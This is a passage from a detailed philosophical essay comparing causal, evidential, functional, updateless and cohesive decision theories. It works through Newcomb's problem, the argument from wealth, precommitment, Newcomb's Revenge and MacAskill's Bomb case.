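Gibbard and Harper also replied with the transparent problem, where EDT agents do as badly as CDT agents, while agents who take one box whatever they see usually get the million. Anyone who counts wealth as evidence for EDT when the box is closed must therefore count it against EDT when the box is open. Arntzenius calls people who leave the visible $1,000 "insane" and denies that their foreseeable riches make them more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares instead keep wealth as the test of a decision theory and reject both CDT and EDT.

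They also ask whether a parent should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. If so, they think it would be strange for another theory to be the correct account of rationality, since the parent would then have reason to hide textbooks that teach the correct theory. But a defender of CDT can also want the daughter to follow FDT, since CDT too favours one-boxing as a strategy. Wanting this doesn't settle what she should do once she sees the million.

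### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius describes another case in which EDT agents end up poorer, this time while CDT agents get richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both the games and the bettor's choices announces whether the bettor will win.

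| Announcement | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| The bettor will win | +$1 | +$2 |
| The bettor will lose | −$2 | −$1 |

After either announcement, an EDT agent expects to do $1 better by betting on the Red Sox, so it always bets on them. A CDT agent reasons that its bet cannot affect the game, so it ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. Over the ten games in Meacham's version, the CDT agent expects nine wins and one loss, for a gain of $7, while the EDT agent expects one win and nine losses, for a loss of $7.

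Arntzenius uses the case to show that the argument from wealth does not favour EDT in general, but his diagnosis of what goes wrong is less helpful to CDT. He says that "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" are bad categories to reason with, because which of them comes true is correlated with the choice of bet. Arntzenius admits that the contents of Newcomb's boxes are also correlated with the choice of boxes, yet he still thinks an agent should reason from the contents. The diagnosis alone therefore does not explain why an agent should ignore the correlation in one case and not in the other.

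In defense of EDT, Ahmed and Price (2010) argue in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed also argues that a loss counts against a theory only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence it has when it chooses. A bettor who has just heard that they will win can foresee $2 from a bet on the Red Sox and only $1 from a bet on the Yankees. Likewise, an agent that sees an empty box cannot foresee getting a million, whatever it does. Schwarz objects that applying this standard amounts to evaluating each act by its expected payoff given the act and the evidence, which is what EDT does. The argument from wealth would then need EDT as a premise.

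Meacham points out that the EDT agent would avoid its losses in both cases if it could bind itself in advance. It would bind itself to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement, and to taking one box before looking into the boxes. Anyone who excuses Eve's loss of Eden because she cannot bind herself could excuse these losses too, and still use the argument from wealth against CDT agents, who sometimes lose even when they can bind themselves. Meacham rejects the excuse, so he does not think that wealth favours EDT over CDT.

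### Testing theories by their success

Greene agrees that EDT's winnings in the original problem do not vindicate it, because its success does not carry over to other problems. He still wants to judge decision theories by their results, as a pharmacist tests medicines, and he calls a theory that passes such tests a "success-first" decision theory. The result of a test depends on what the experimenter varies.

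If an experimenter varies the agent's act and holds fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the contents of the boxes, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether or not the agent can see inside. Suppose the experimenter instead varies the decision theory that agents use and lets the predictor examine each agent. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get $1,000,000, and the others $1,000. The theory causes this gain, because it affects the prediction. Greene thinks that much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which of these experiments measures rationality.

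He favours testing theories by how well the agents who use them do. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he finds it odd that one should do worse because it is more rational. For the test to be fair, the agents need accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and their theory may affect their rewards only through what it leads them to do. A demon that kills everyone who uses CDT would show nothing about CDT, just as poisoning the patients in a drug trial would show nothing about the drug.

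This test does not favour every theory that recommends one-boxing. In the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, people cannot prevent the lesion by abstaining or by adopting a theory that tells them to abstain. Success-first theories therefore tell people who enjoy smoking to smoke, as CDT does. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

If the prediction was made before the agent was born, the agent's theory could not have caused it. Greene says that comparing the wealth of such agents measures the effectiveness of whatever produced them, not the agents' rationality. His argument therefore applies only to agents that could have adopted their theory in time to influence the prediction.

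A defender of causal decision theory can accept every result and still deny that the rational act is whatever the most successful theory recommends. Levy took a similar position on drinking the toxin. Greene concedes that someone who cares only about the effects of acts has no puzzle to solve.

### Who faces the same choice?

Schwarz objects to the comparison itself. He imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this doesn't show that they make better choices. Greene's conditions would exclude this dinner, because the host offers menus based on the guests' theories. But Schwarz's point is more general. An agent choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 has better options than one choosing between nothing and $1,000,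 whatever caused the difference.

A comparison of wealth therefore needs a rule for deciding which agents face the same choice. Schwarz counts two agents as facing the same choice only if everything relevant that they cannot control is the same for both. Ahmed requires them to have the same information when they choose. FDT's defenders group together all agents that face the same problem, whatever they go on to see in the boxes. Applying these rules to all three cases shows which choice does better:

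| Agents face the same choice if they share | Closed large box | Transparent boxes, seen full | Yankees and Red Sox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant they cannot control (Schwarz) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Yankees |
| Their information when they choose (Ahmed) | One box | Both boxes | Red Sox |
| The problem as a whole (FDT) | One box | One box | Yankees |

The first row matches the recommendations of CDT, the second those of EDT and the third those of FDT. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own rule, and he thinks defenders of the other rules have none either. He concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question.

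Other writers try to separate an agent's own contribution from its luck. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He defends CDT against the old argument from wealth, then constructs a new problem in which, he says, a sound argument of this kind counts against EDT. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they end up with.

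Schwarz's verdict is too sweeping if the question is which strategy to have before the prediction. The comparison answers that question without begging it, and CDT agrees with the answer, provided that the agent's strategy can still influence the forecast. If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the agent should want to be disposed to leave the $1,000. But this does not settle what an agent should do when it already sees the million. If two agents each see a full box, one that takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than one that takes only the full box. To show that the two-boxer chose badly, a one-boxer needs a further reason to act on the strategy that was best in advance, such as FDT's argument that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had.

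## What is the case for carrying out the strategy when the moment comes?

An agent that can already see the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, so any reason to leave it has to come from the strategy itself. Some philosophers find that reason in a plan the agent made earlier. Others think the agent should do what it would have planned, even if it never made a plan.

### Theories that need an earlier plan

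The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. Decision theorists usually assume that what an agent should do partway through a plan depends only on what can still happen from there. McClennen called this assumption separability and rejected it. He thought an agent should carry out a plan that it adopted because it looked best at the start, provided nothing has happened since that the plan did not allow for. He argued on practical grounds that a resolute agent does better than a sophisticated agent by a standard both share, because it gets the million without paying for a way to bind itself.

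Gauthier, who defended drinking Kavka's toxin, argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when that means carrying out a threat that has failed. Suppose a farmer threatens to burn a bridge he needs unless his neighbour pays him, and the neighbour refuses. If the disposition to carry out such threats was worth having, the farmer should now burn the bridge. By 1994 Gauthier also required that carrying out a plan leave the agent better off than if it had never made the plan. Burning the bridge fails this test, because a farmer who had made no threat would still have a bridge. Paying the driver in Parfit's story passes, because a traveller who never meant to pay would have died in the desert.

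McClennen and the later Gauthier disagree about what to do when a predictor makes a mistake. In the transparent problem where the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best plan includes leaving the $1,000 if the box is empty. McClennen's agent follows the plan and gets nothing, because the plan allowed for this outcome. Under Gauthier's test, the agent may abandon the plan, since without it the agent would probably have found the same empty box and taken the $1,000. But a good predictor foresees this too, so an agent that applies Gauthier's test can expect about $11,000 in this version, while McClennen's agent can expect $990,990.

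The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a weaker requirement to keep to plans. In his 1987 theory, people benefit from settling some questions and leaving them settled, because they have little time to think and need to fit what they do today to what they will do next month. It can be rational to carry out a plan without reconsidering it if the habit of not reconsidering serves the person well. This gives people a reason not to reopen a question, but no reason to act against their answer once they have reopened it. In later work on the toxin puzzle, Bratman proposed asking whether the person would regret having kept to the plan once it is over. Someone who stays sober through a party is usually glad the next morning, but someone who has drunk the toxin is not, because the million was in the account before they drank. Bratman therefore disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, and his test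 seems to favour taking both boxes as well.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines two ways of defending resoluteness. Some arguments, like Bratman's, defend not reconsidering a plan. Others are based on evaluating ways of deliberating instead of acts. According to these arguments, it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act the agent does not prefer.

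An agent that first hears of the boxes when it is standing in front of them has made no plan. Only the early version of Gauthier's theory could apply to it, because that version requires just a disposition, while the other theories require an actual plan.

### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

Meacham looks for a theory without this limitation, and he begins with a case in which Eve is expelled from Eden for accepting every piece of an apple. Satan cuts the apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled, which is worth −10.

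No single piece can turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so CDT and EDT both recommend accepting each piece, and Eve ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by declining everything and almost 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne excused the theories on the ground that Eve would have been safe if she could have bound herself. Meacham states their excuse as a general rule, the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He attacks the principle by comparing it with another excuse some philosophers have made for CDT.

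That excuse concerns a case from Gibbard and Harper called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has already written down the city where it will look for him. Whichever city the man settles on, he then expects Death there and thinks the other city better, so CDT gives him no stable answer. Some defenders of CDT reply that the instability goes away if the man can let a chance device decide. Meacham answers that this changes the case, because a man with a coin that Death cannot predict has an even chance of surviving, whereas the man in the original case has almost none. CDT's bad advice in the original case is not excused by its good advice when such a coin is available, and the same is true of Eve's case.

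Meacham does accept a weaker excuse. If no decision theory could keep an agent out of trouble without binding, it would be unfair to blame any one theory for failing to do so. To show that this excuse does not work for CDT and EDT either, he needs a theory that lets Eve stop of her own accord.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's theory tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and a decision problem includes what the agent believes and wants at the time. Cohesive decision theory ranks a comprehensive strategy CS by

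CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where w runs over the possible ways the world could be, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows CS, and iu(w) is the value it initially placed on w. The agent should then perform the act that the top-ranked strategy assigns to its present situation. The theory has an evidential and a causal version, depending on how the agent makes the supposition.

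Suppose the agent faces transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time about what it would do on seeing a full box. On the evidential version, the best strategy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which is worth $990,010, as before. When the agent sees the million, it becomes certain that the large box is full. It uses this certainty to find out which part of the strategy applies, not to rank the strategies again, and that part requires it to leave the $1,000. As Meacham points out, what an agent has learned still affects what it does.

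On the causal version, the result depends on when the forecast was made. If the agent's strategy is one of the causes of the forecast, the figures are the same. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the box has some probability q of being full whatever strategy the agent follows, so always taking both boxes is better by q × $1,000. Meacham attributes one-boxing only to the evidential versions of his theory.

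Cohesive decision theory also lets Eve stop. Accepting only the first hundred pieces is worth 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰. No finite number of pieces is best, since one more is always slightly better, so Meacham allows any strategy whose value comes close enough to the upper limit of 1. Eve may therefore stop at a hundred, but when the next piece arrives, she may instead follow a strategy that stops at two hundred, and nothing in the theory prevents her from switching again and again. McClennen's, Gauthier's and Bratman's theories do better here, because they let an actual plan single out one of many acceptable strategies. If Eve planned to stop at a hundred, they require her to do so.

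A second version of the formula uses the agent's current values instead of its initial ones, and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial probabilities might have been. If someone first cares about everyone's happiness and later cares only about money, the first version implies that they should keep promoting everyone's happiness. The second implies that they should pursue money, but still with the strategy that looks best given their initial probabilities.

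Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities when it now knows more. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the question assumes that his theory is wrong. He says the reason to believe his theory is that it gives intuitively correct recommendations. This defence is modest, because Meacham lists one-boxing when the agent can see the million among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

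He also admits that cohesive decision theory implies an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, even though she expects that she would give in and start drinking there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink. The theory's formula ranks strategies by how well things turn out if the agent follows them, and ignores the chance that the agent won't. A sophisticated agent would take that chance into account and stay at home.

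### Updateless decision theory and FDT

Wei Dai put forward a similar idea on LessWrong in 2009, under the name of updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that has observed o ordinarily chooses the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | a, o) × u(w).

An updateless agent chooses the strategy s with the highest value of

Σ P(w | s) × u(w),

using the probabilities it had before it observed o, and then performs the act that s assigns to o. Abram Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, describes this as treating strategies instead of acts as the agent's options. In this form, UDT hardly differs from the evidential version of Meacham's theory. But Dai also thought of the agent as an algorithm whose output can matter wherever something runs it or predicts it, and FDT is built on that thought.

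Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function the machines compute. A reliable predictor has an accurate model of the agent, which works like a second calculator. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines its decision function giving that output everywhere, including in the predictor's model, so it imagines an empty box. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not eliminate it.

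A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not contain a model of the agent's decision procedure. An FDT agent therefore treats its risk of cancer as the same whether or not it smokes, and it smokes if it enjoys smoking.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* compares what an agent supposes when it considers an act under each of the three theories. Under EDT, the agent supposes it has learned that it chose the act, which can change the probability of anything correlated with that choice, including its causes. Under CDT, the agent supposes that something sets the act directly, and holds everything causally upstream fixed. Under FDT, the agent supposes that the decision function has a different output.

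Two agents who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because its choice has no effect on its twin and defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Two CDT agents therefore leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent cooperates, because it reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does. An EDT agent also cooperates, but only because cooperating would be evidence that its twin cooperates too.

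The theories differ in which probabilities they use and in what they let vary with the choice. Both differences affect their recommendations:

| Theory | Closed box, forecast made before the agent's birth | Visible million, forecast made during the agent's life | Visible million, forecast made before the agent's birth | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
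| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes | Abstain |
| Cohesive, causal version | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Cohesive, evidential version | One box | One box | One box | Abstain |
| FDT | One box | One box | One box | Smoke |

The table uses the usual reading of the smoking case, in which an agent's choice is evidence about whether it has the lesion. Only FDT recommends both taking one box in every version of Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking case. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT as the theory that solves the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

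FDT achieves this by relying on a supposition that is hard to interpret. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that will take one box has to imagine its function returning "both boxes", which is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 does not equal 7,336. The agent also needs to know what else would be different if the function returned that output.

### The argument from precommitment

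Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT by imagining a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments, one to take only one box in Newcomb's problem and one not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The agent would accept the first and reject the second, so it already treats the predictor differently from the lesion. An FDT agent makes the same distinction without a binding commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that can take one box doesn't need to pay for something that forces it to.

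A causal decision theorist can reply, as Schwarz does, that this supports signing a contract on Tuesday but not leaving the money on Friday. The agent accepted the loss of $1,000 as part of a package that also included a likely $1 million, and it doesn't follow that the loss is worth accepting by itself.

The argument also doesn't support everything FDT recommends. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent would refuse the contract, so the argument gives no support to one-boxing in that case. FDT still recommends taking one box, purely because of subjunctive dependence. Someone who doubts that this kind of dependence should guide choice could accept the whole argument about contracts and still endorse only the policy of the successor that a CDT agent would build, which takes one box only if the predictor examined it after its creation.

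### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory to live by is itself a decision problem, to which a sufficiently general theory applies. That theory may then recommend a rival. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending, given certain beliefs and values, if an agent who follows it behaves according to one of the strategies it ranks highest.

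A theory can fail this test even if nothing is wrong with it. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has landed heads, but also knows that it will forget this before it can bet. It would rather be guaranteed to bet on heads than follow a theory that will use its later, less informed beliefs. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents that expect to revise their beliefs correctly, keep the same values and go on following their theory.

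EDT and CDT still fail, because each can rank another strategy above what its own agents do. EDT does this in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it ranks taking one box whatever the agent sees more highly, and CDT does it in Satan's Apple, where it ranks stopping after a hundred pieces more highly. Both theories would pass if the agents could bind themselves, but that defence depends on the Binding Principle. Cohesive decision theory passes because it tells the agent to follow whichever strategy it ranks highest.

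Since the theory passes the test almost by definition, its success is weak evidence that it is correct. Two cohesive agents with different initial probabilities could each endorse their own strategy and condemn the other's. A defender of CDT may also deny that the test is relevant. If the best strategy and the best act can differ, a correct theory of rational acts need not be the most profitable theory to have. This reply is convincing when a predictor rewards dispositions, but less so for Satan's Apple, where nobody examines Eve's dispositions and she brings about the disaster through her own choices.

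Self-recommendation matters in practice for an agent that can change how it makes decisions, because it has a reason to switch if its decision theory ranks another one higher. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, which they call "tiling", and sketch some basic results for several versions of UDT.

### Choices that work against each other

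A similar argument holds that an agent's choices should at least not undo one another. Meacham discusses Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, in which they do undo one another. The man is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired, thirsty and hungry.

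If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he expects Death there, then turns back towards the other until he expects Death there instead. He goes on like this for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have foreseen this. If he had chosen either city at the start and walked straight there, he would have been no more likely to die and would have had four hours to rest.

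A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem can also seem to work against itself, since it would pay on Tuesday to be bound to a strategy and pay on Thursday to be released from it. Demski objects to this kind of conflict on the grounds that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose.

But the complaint about disunity is much stronger against CDT in the desert than in front of the boxes. The man in the desert walks back over ground he has just covered, and nobody benefits. The agent on Friday does not undo anything it achieved on Tuesday, because the forecast is already made. If it could escape its bonds in a way the predictor had not foreseen, it would leave with $1,001,000, which its earlier self would have welcomed.

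Demski does not claim that coherence alone requires an agent to be updateless. He tentatively suggests that an agent may treat some of what it learns as information about what to care about. After a coin toss, for example, it may care only about the world where the coin landed the way it did. It could then refuse to pay for gains in the other world without undermining its own goals. On this view, an agent that always updates treats everything it learns this way, while a fully updateless agent treats nothing this way.

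### Judging whole decision procedures

Demski's main argument concerns what a decision problem is. Philosophers often describe one by stating what an agent believes, what it wants, and what it can do. Demski calls this a decision-point. This description is enough for someone who wants advice about what to do next, but it leaves open whether an agent that follows a given theory could ever be in that position.

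For the purpose of designing agents, Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The outcome may depend on what the procedure would choose at several decision-points, including some that a predictor only imagines. It may not depend on how the procedure reaches its choices, so the problem cannot reward agents merely for using a particular theory.

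Under this definition, any decision procedure can be placed in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an updateless procedure earns far more on average than a CDT procedure.

The smoking lesion is harder to set up. A CDT agent that enjoys smoking and knows how it decides expects to smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so its smoking is no sign of the lesion, and it cannot believe that the statistics about other people apply to it. The usual statement of the problem therefore gives this agent beliefs that do not match what would happen if it actually faced the problem. Demski calls such a problem miscalibrated and thinks it is a mistake to blame a theory for doing badly in one.

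What counts as calibrated turns out to be crucial. Demski offers two definitions:

- Under observation calibration, an agent that observes o must have the probabilities that are actually correct given o. A predictor may still imagine the agent seeing a full box when the real box is empty.
- Under subjective-state calibration, the agent's beliefs must be correct across all the occasions on which the problem consults an agent in that state, including imagined ones. An agent that seems to see a full box must therefore allow for the possibility that it exists only in the predictor's imagination.

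If the first definition is right and average payoff is the measure of success, the updateless strategy is the best one for any given problem. The second definition lets an ordinary CDT agent reach the same choice. Let h be the probability that the agent is only part of the forecast, and suppose it cares about how much money the real agent gets. If it is part of the forecast, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth at least $999,000. If it is the real agent, leaving the $1,000 costs $1,000. One-boxing is better if

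h × $999,000 > (1 − h) × $1,000,

or h > 0.001. The agent has used everything it knows and considered only the effects of its act, but it still leaves the money. Of course, this works only if the predictor's model is detailed enough for an agent to wonder whether it is inside it. A predictor that relies on a questionnaire gives it no such reason.

Demski acknowledges that UDT has a disadvantage. CDT and EDT require only the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, while UDT also requires a prior, which the decision problem does not supply. UDT therefore yields a best procedure for each calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best in all of them.

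Calibration is also open to dispute. David Lewis, who defended CDT, accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge might never face a Newcomb problem. He thought decision theory should advise partly rational agents too, and such agents may well be wrong about how they will choose. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build flaws into an agent, but grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. He thinks a more realistic theory would have to replace calibration with guarantees about what agents can learn.

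The argument does show that a theory's critics should check whether its followers could reach the position in which its advice sounds absurd. But if the predictor is only 99% accurate, some followers will sometimes reach it. An agent in that position wants to know what to do there. The average payoff of its procedure across all the other cases helps with that only if the agent already has a reason to follow the procedure that does best on average.

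### A separate theory of commitment

Both sides may be right about different things. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that FDT's supporters stop presenting their view as a theory of rational choice. Suppose a predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless its victim pays $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Everyone agrees that a person who can commit in advance to refusing should do so. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.

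Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied thinks commitment theory makes the same practical recommendations as FDT, including the fatal one in the Bomb case, without implying that they are rational. A person who keeps the great commitment cooperates with their past self. Schmied thinks this is psychologically possible, just as deciding in the evening to get up early can be enough to get someone out of bed.

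Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically" good, but CDT favours it only for future forecasts. Once a predictor has made its forecast, honouring the commitment costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so a CDT agent would exclude such cases. Schmied answers that predictors have examined almost nobody closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of people, but Meacham's agent, whose predictor finished before the agent was born, would still have to choose whether its commitment should cover past forecasts.

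The content of the commitment is also uncertain. One reader asked whether they had just committed to demanding $9 whenever they had to split $10 with someone who could refuse and leave both with nothing. That commitment earns them $9 if the other person foresees it and gives in. If the other person has committed to refusing anything less than half, both get nothing. Whether a commitment would have been good therefore depends on the other side's commitments, and on the point in time and the probabilities the agent uses to judge it. UDT's supporters already disagree about these matters, and they would still disagree under a new name.

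Another commenter, whom Schmied addresses as Wei, objected to giving up the word "rational". Wei argued that a better understanding of rationality might let people simply do what is rational at all times, so it is too early to concede that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied replied that rationality could have two facets, one for choice and one for commitment. Demski rejects such a division. If finding the best strategy and finding the best act are separate questions, an agent can answer both correctly and still not know whether to leave the $1,000.

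Schmied does not accept commitment theory as the final word either, and offers it mainly to start the conversation. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series of posts containing the proposal, says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that these commitments are true.

Commitment theory settles what to do in advance, at least for forecasts nobody has made yet, but defenders of CDT already agreed about that. The dispute concerns an agent that has made a commitment and is still free to break it. If the commitment has turned the agent into Schwarz's automaton, the agent has no choice left. If the commitment has instead made the agent care strongly about keeping faith with its past self, the agent now wants something besides money. CDT then recommends taking one box, provided that the agent values its loyalty at more than $1,000, much as Kavka's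 proud promise-keepers have a reason to drink the toxin. Schmied's proposal gives an agent that wants only money no new reason to leave the $1,000.

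## What is the case for abandoning the strategy when the moment comes?

An agent in front of the boxes can affect only what it does next. According to the argument from control, the value of its whole strategy therefore gives it no reason to one-box now. One-boxing was the better strategy only because it influenced the forecast, which has already been made.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed, who defends EDT, tries to use this kind of reasoning against CDT. Two-boxers say an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some other act it can identify would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, and describes a case, Newcomb Insurance, in which CDT agents violate it. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes the case and replies to it.

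In this version the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor correctly predicted its choice. Betting that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the prediction was right.

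| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that the forecast was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that the forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that the forecast was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

For each plan that ends with a bet that the forecast was correct, another plan pays $50 more in both columns. Taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong dominates taking one box and betting that it was correct, and taking one box and betting that it was wrong dominates taking both and betting that it was correct.

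A sophisticated CDT agent still carries out one of the two inferior plans. It knows that when it bets, it will be confident in the predictor and bet that the forecast was right. It therefore prefers one box if it thinks the predictor expected one-boxing ($125 against $25), and both boxes if it thinks the predictor expected two-boxing ($25 against −$75). Either way, it can name a plan that would have paid $50 more. Ahmed concludes that the two-boxers' principle is "completely unmotivated".

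Schwarz replies that the better plan is never among the agent's options. Suppose the predictor expected one-boxing and the agent is on course for $125. The plan that pays $175 differs from the agent's own plan in both choices. If the agent changed only its choice of boxes, it would get $25, and if it changed only its bet, it would get $75. It cannot make both changes, because it makes the two choices at different times. Schwarz compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects would do better still if the other player cooperated, but cannot bring that about. Judging the agent by its whole plan credits it with control that it lacks. It would have that control if it made both choices at once, and the table would then describe its real options.

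The supposedly better plans are also better only once the forecast is fixed. If a predictor that is right 99% of the time can still read the agent's strategy, the expected payoffs, in the order of the table, are $123, $75, $25 and −$23. The best strategy before the forecast is therefore one of the dominated plans, taking one box and betting that the forecast was right. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends the same plan at the moment of choice, so an agent that follows it would do the same thing as an agent that keeps its strategy.

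A resolute agent can question Schwarz's premise, since it controls its later acts by adopting a plan. This reply is good early in a sequence of choices, but not at the last choice, when the plan has no later acts to guide. The argument from control therefore refutes the idea that every act in a good plan is good because the plan is, but not the claim that having adopted a plan is itself a reason to carry it out, since that claim does not depend on what the act would cause.

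### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz also doubts that one-boxing is the best disposition to have. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. The predictor has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if the agent would take only the opaque box.

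Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and FDT agents would. But agents leave with $1,000 if they are disposed to one-box in the original problem, and with $1,001,000 if they are disposed to two-box in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares might call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, because they count a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz sees no difference between it and Newcomb's original problem, since both predictors give a million to agents with a disposition they favour. A one-boxer will answer that an agent in the original problem can at least earn the million by how it acts there. A two-boxer denies that any act earns the million in either problem, so the two sides will disagree about fairness for the same reason they disagree about how many boxes to take. Demski's more permissive definition of a decision problem lets the outcome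 depend on choices that a predictor only imagines, so it includes Newcomb's Revenge.

If both problems are legitimate, the best disposition depends on how likely each of them is. Let n be the probability of meeting Newcomb's problem and v the probability of meeting Newcomb's Revenge, with predictors that are never wrong. A disposition to one-box in the original problem gains $999,000 there and loses $1,000,000 in the other, so it is worth having if

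n × $999,000 > v × $1,000,000.

For one-boxing to be the better policy, Newcomb's problem has to be slightly more likely than its opposite, in which the predictor rewards two-boxing. An agent that met each problem once would earn $1,001,000 as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer.

Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, while demons that punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a good reason to expect n to exceed v in ordinary life. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so their cooperation doesn't necessarily show that a purely selfish agent should follow FDT.

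Newcomb's Revenge limits the claim that one-boxing is the strategy to follow through on, because that claim depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. It does not refute following through itself, since an updateless agent could accept the whole calculation and choose its strategy accordingly, even if that meant two-boxing in the original problem.

### Bomb

Keeping the strategy in the transparent Newcomb problem costs $1,000. In a case from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent that keeps the strategy dies.

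The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would choose, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and no bomb there if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of it, and will never face another predictor.

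CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the agent would have found no bomb and saved $100. An agent disposed to take Left even when it sees a bomb has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while an agent disposed to take Right almost always pays $100. Judged in advance, Left is therefore the better strategy unless such a death is worse than losing $100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴ = $10²⁶.

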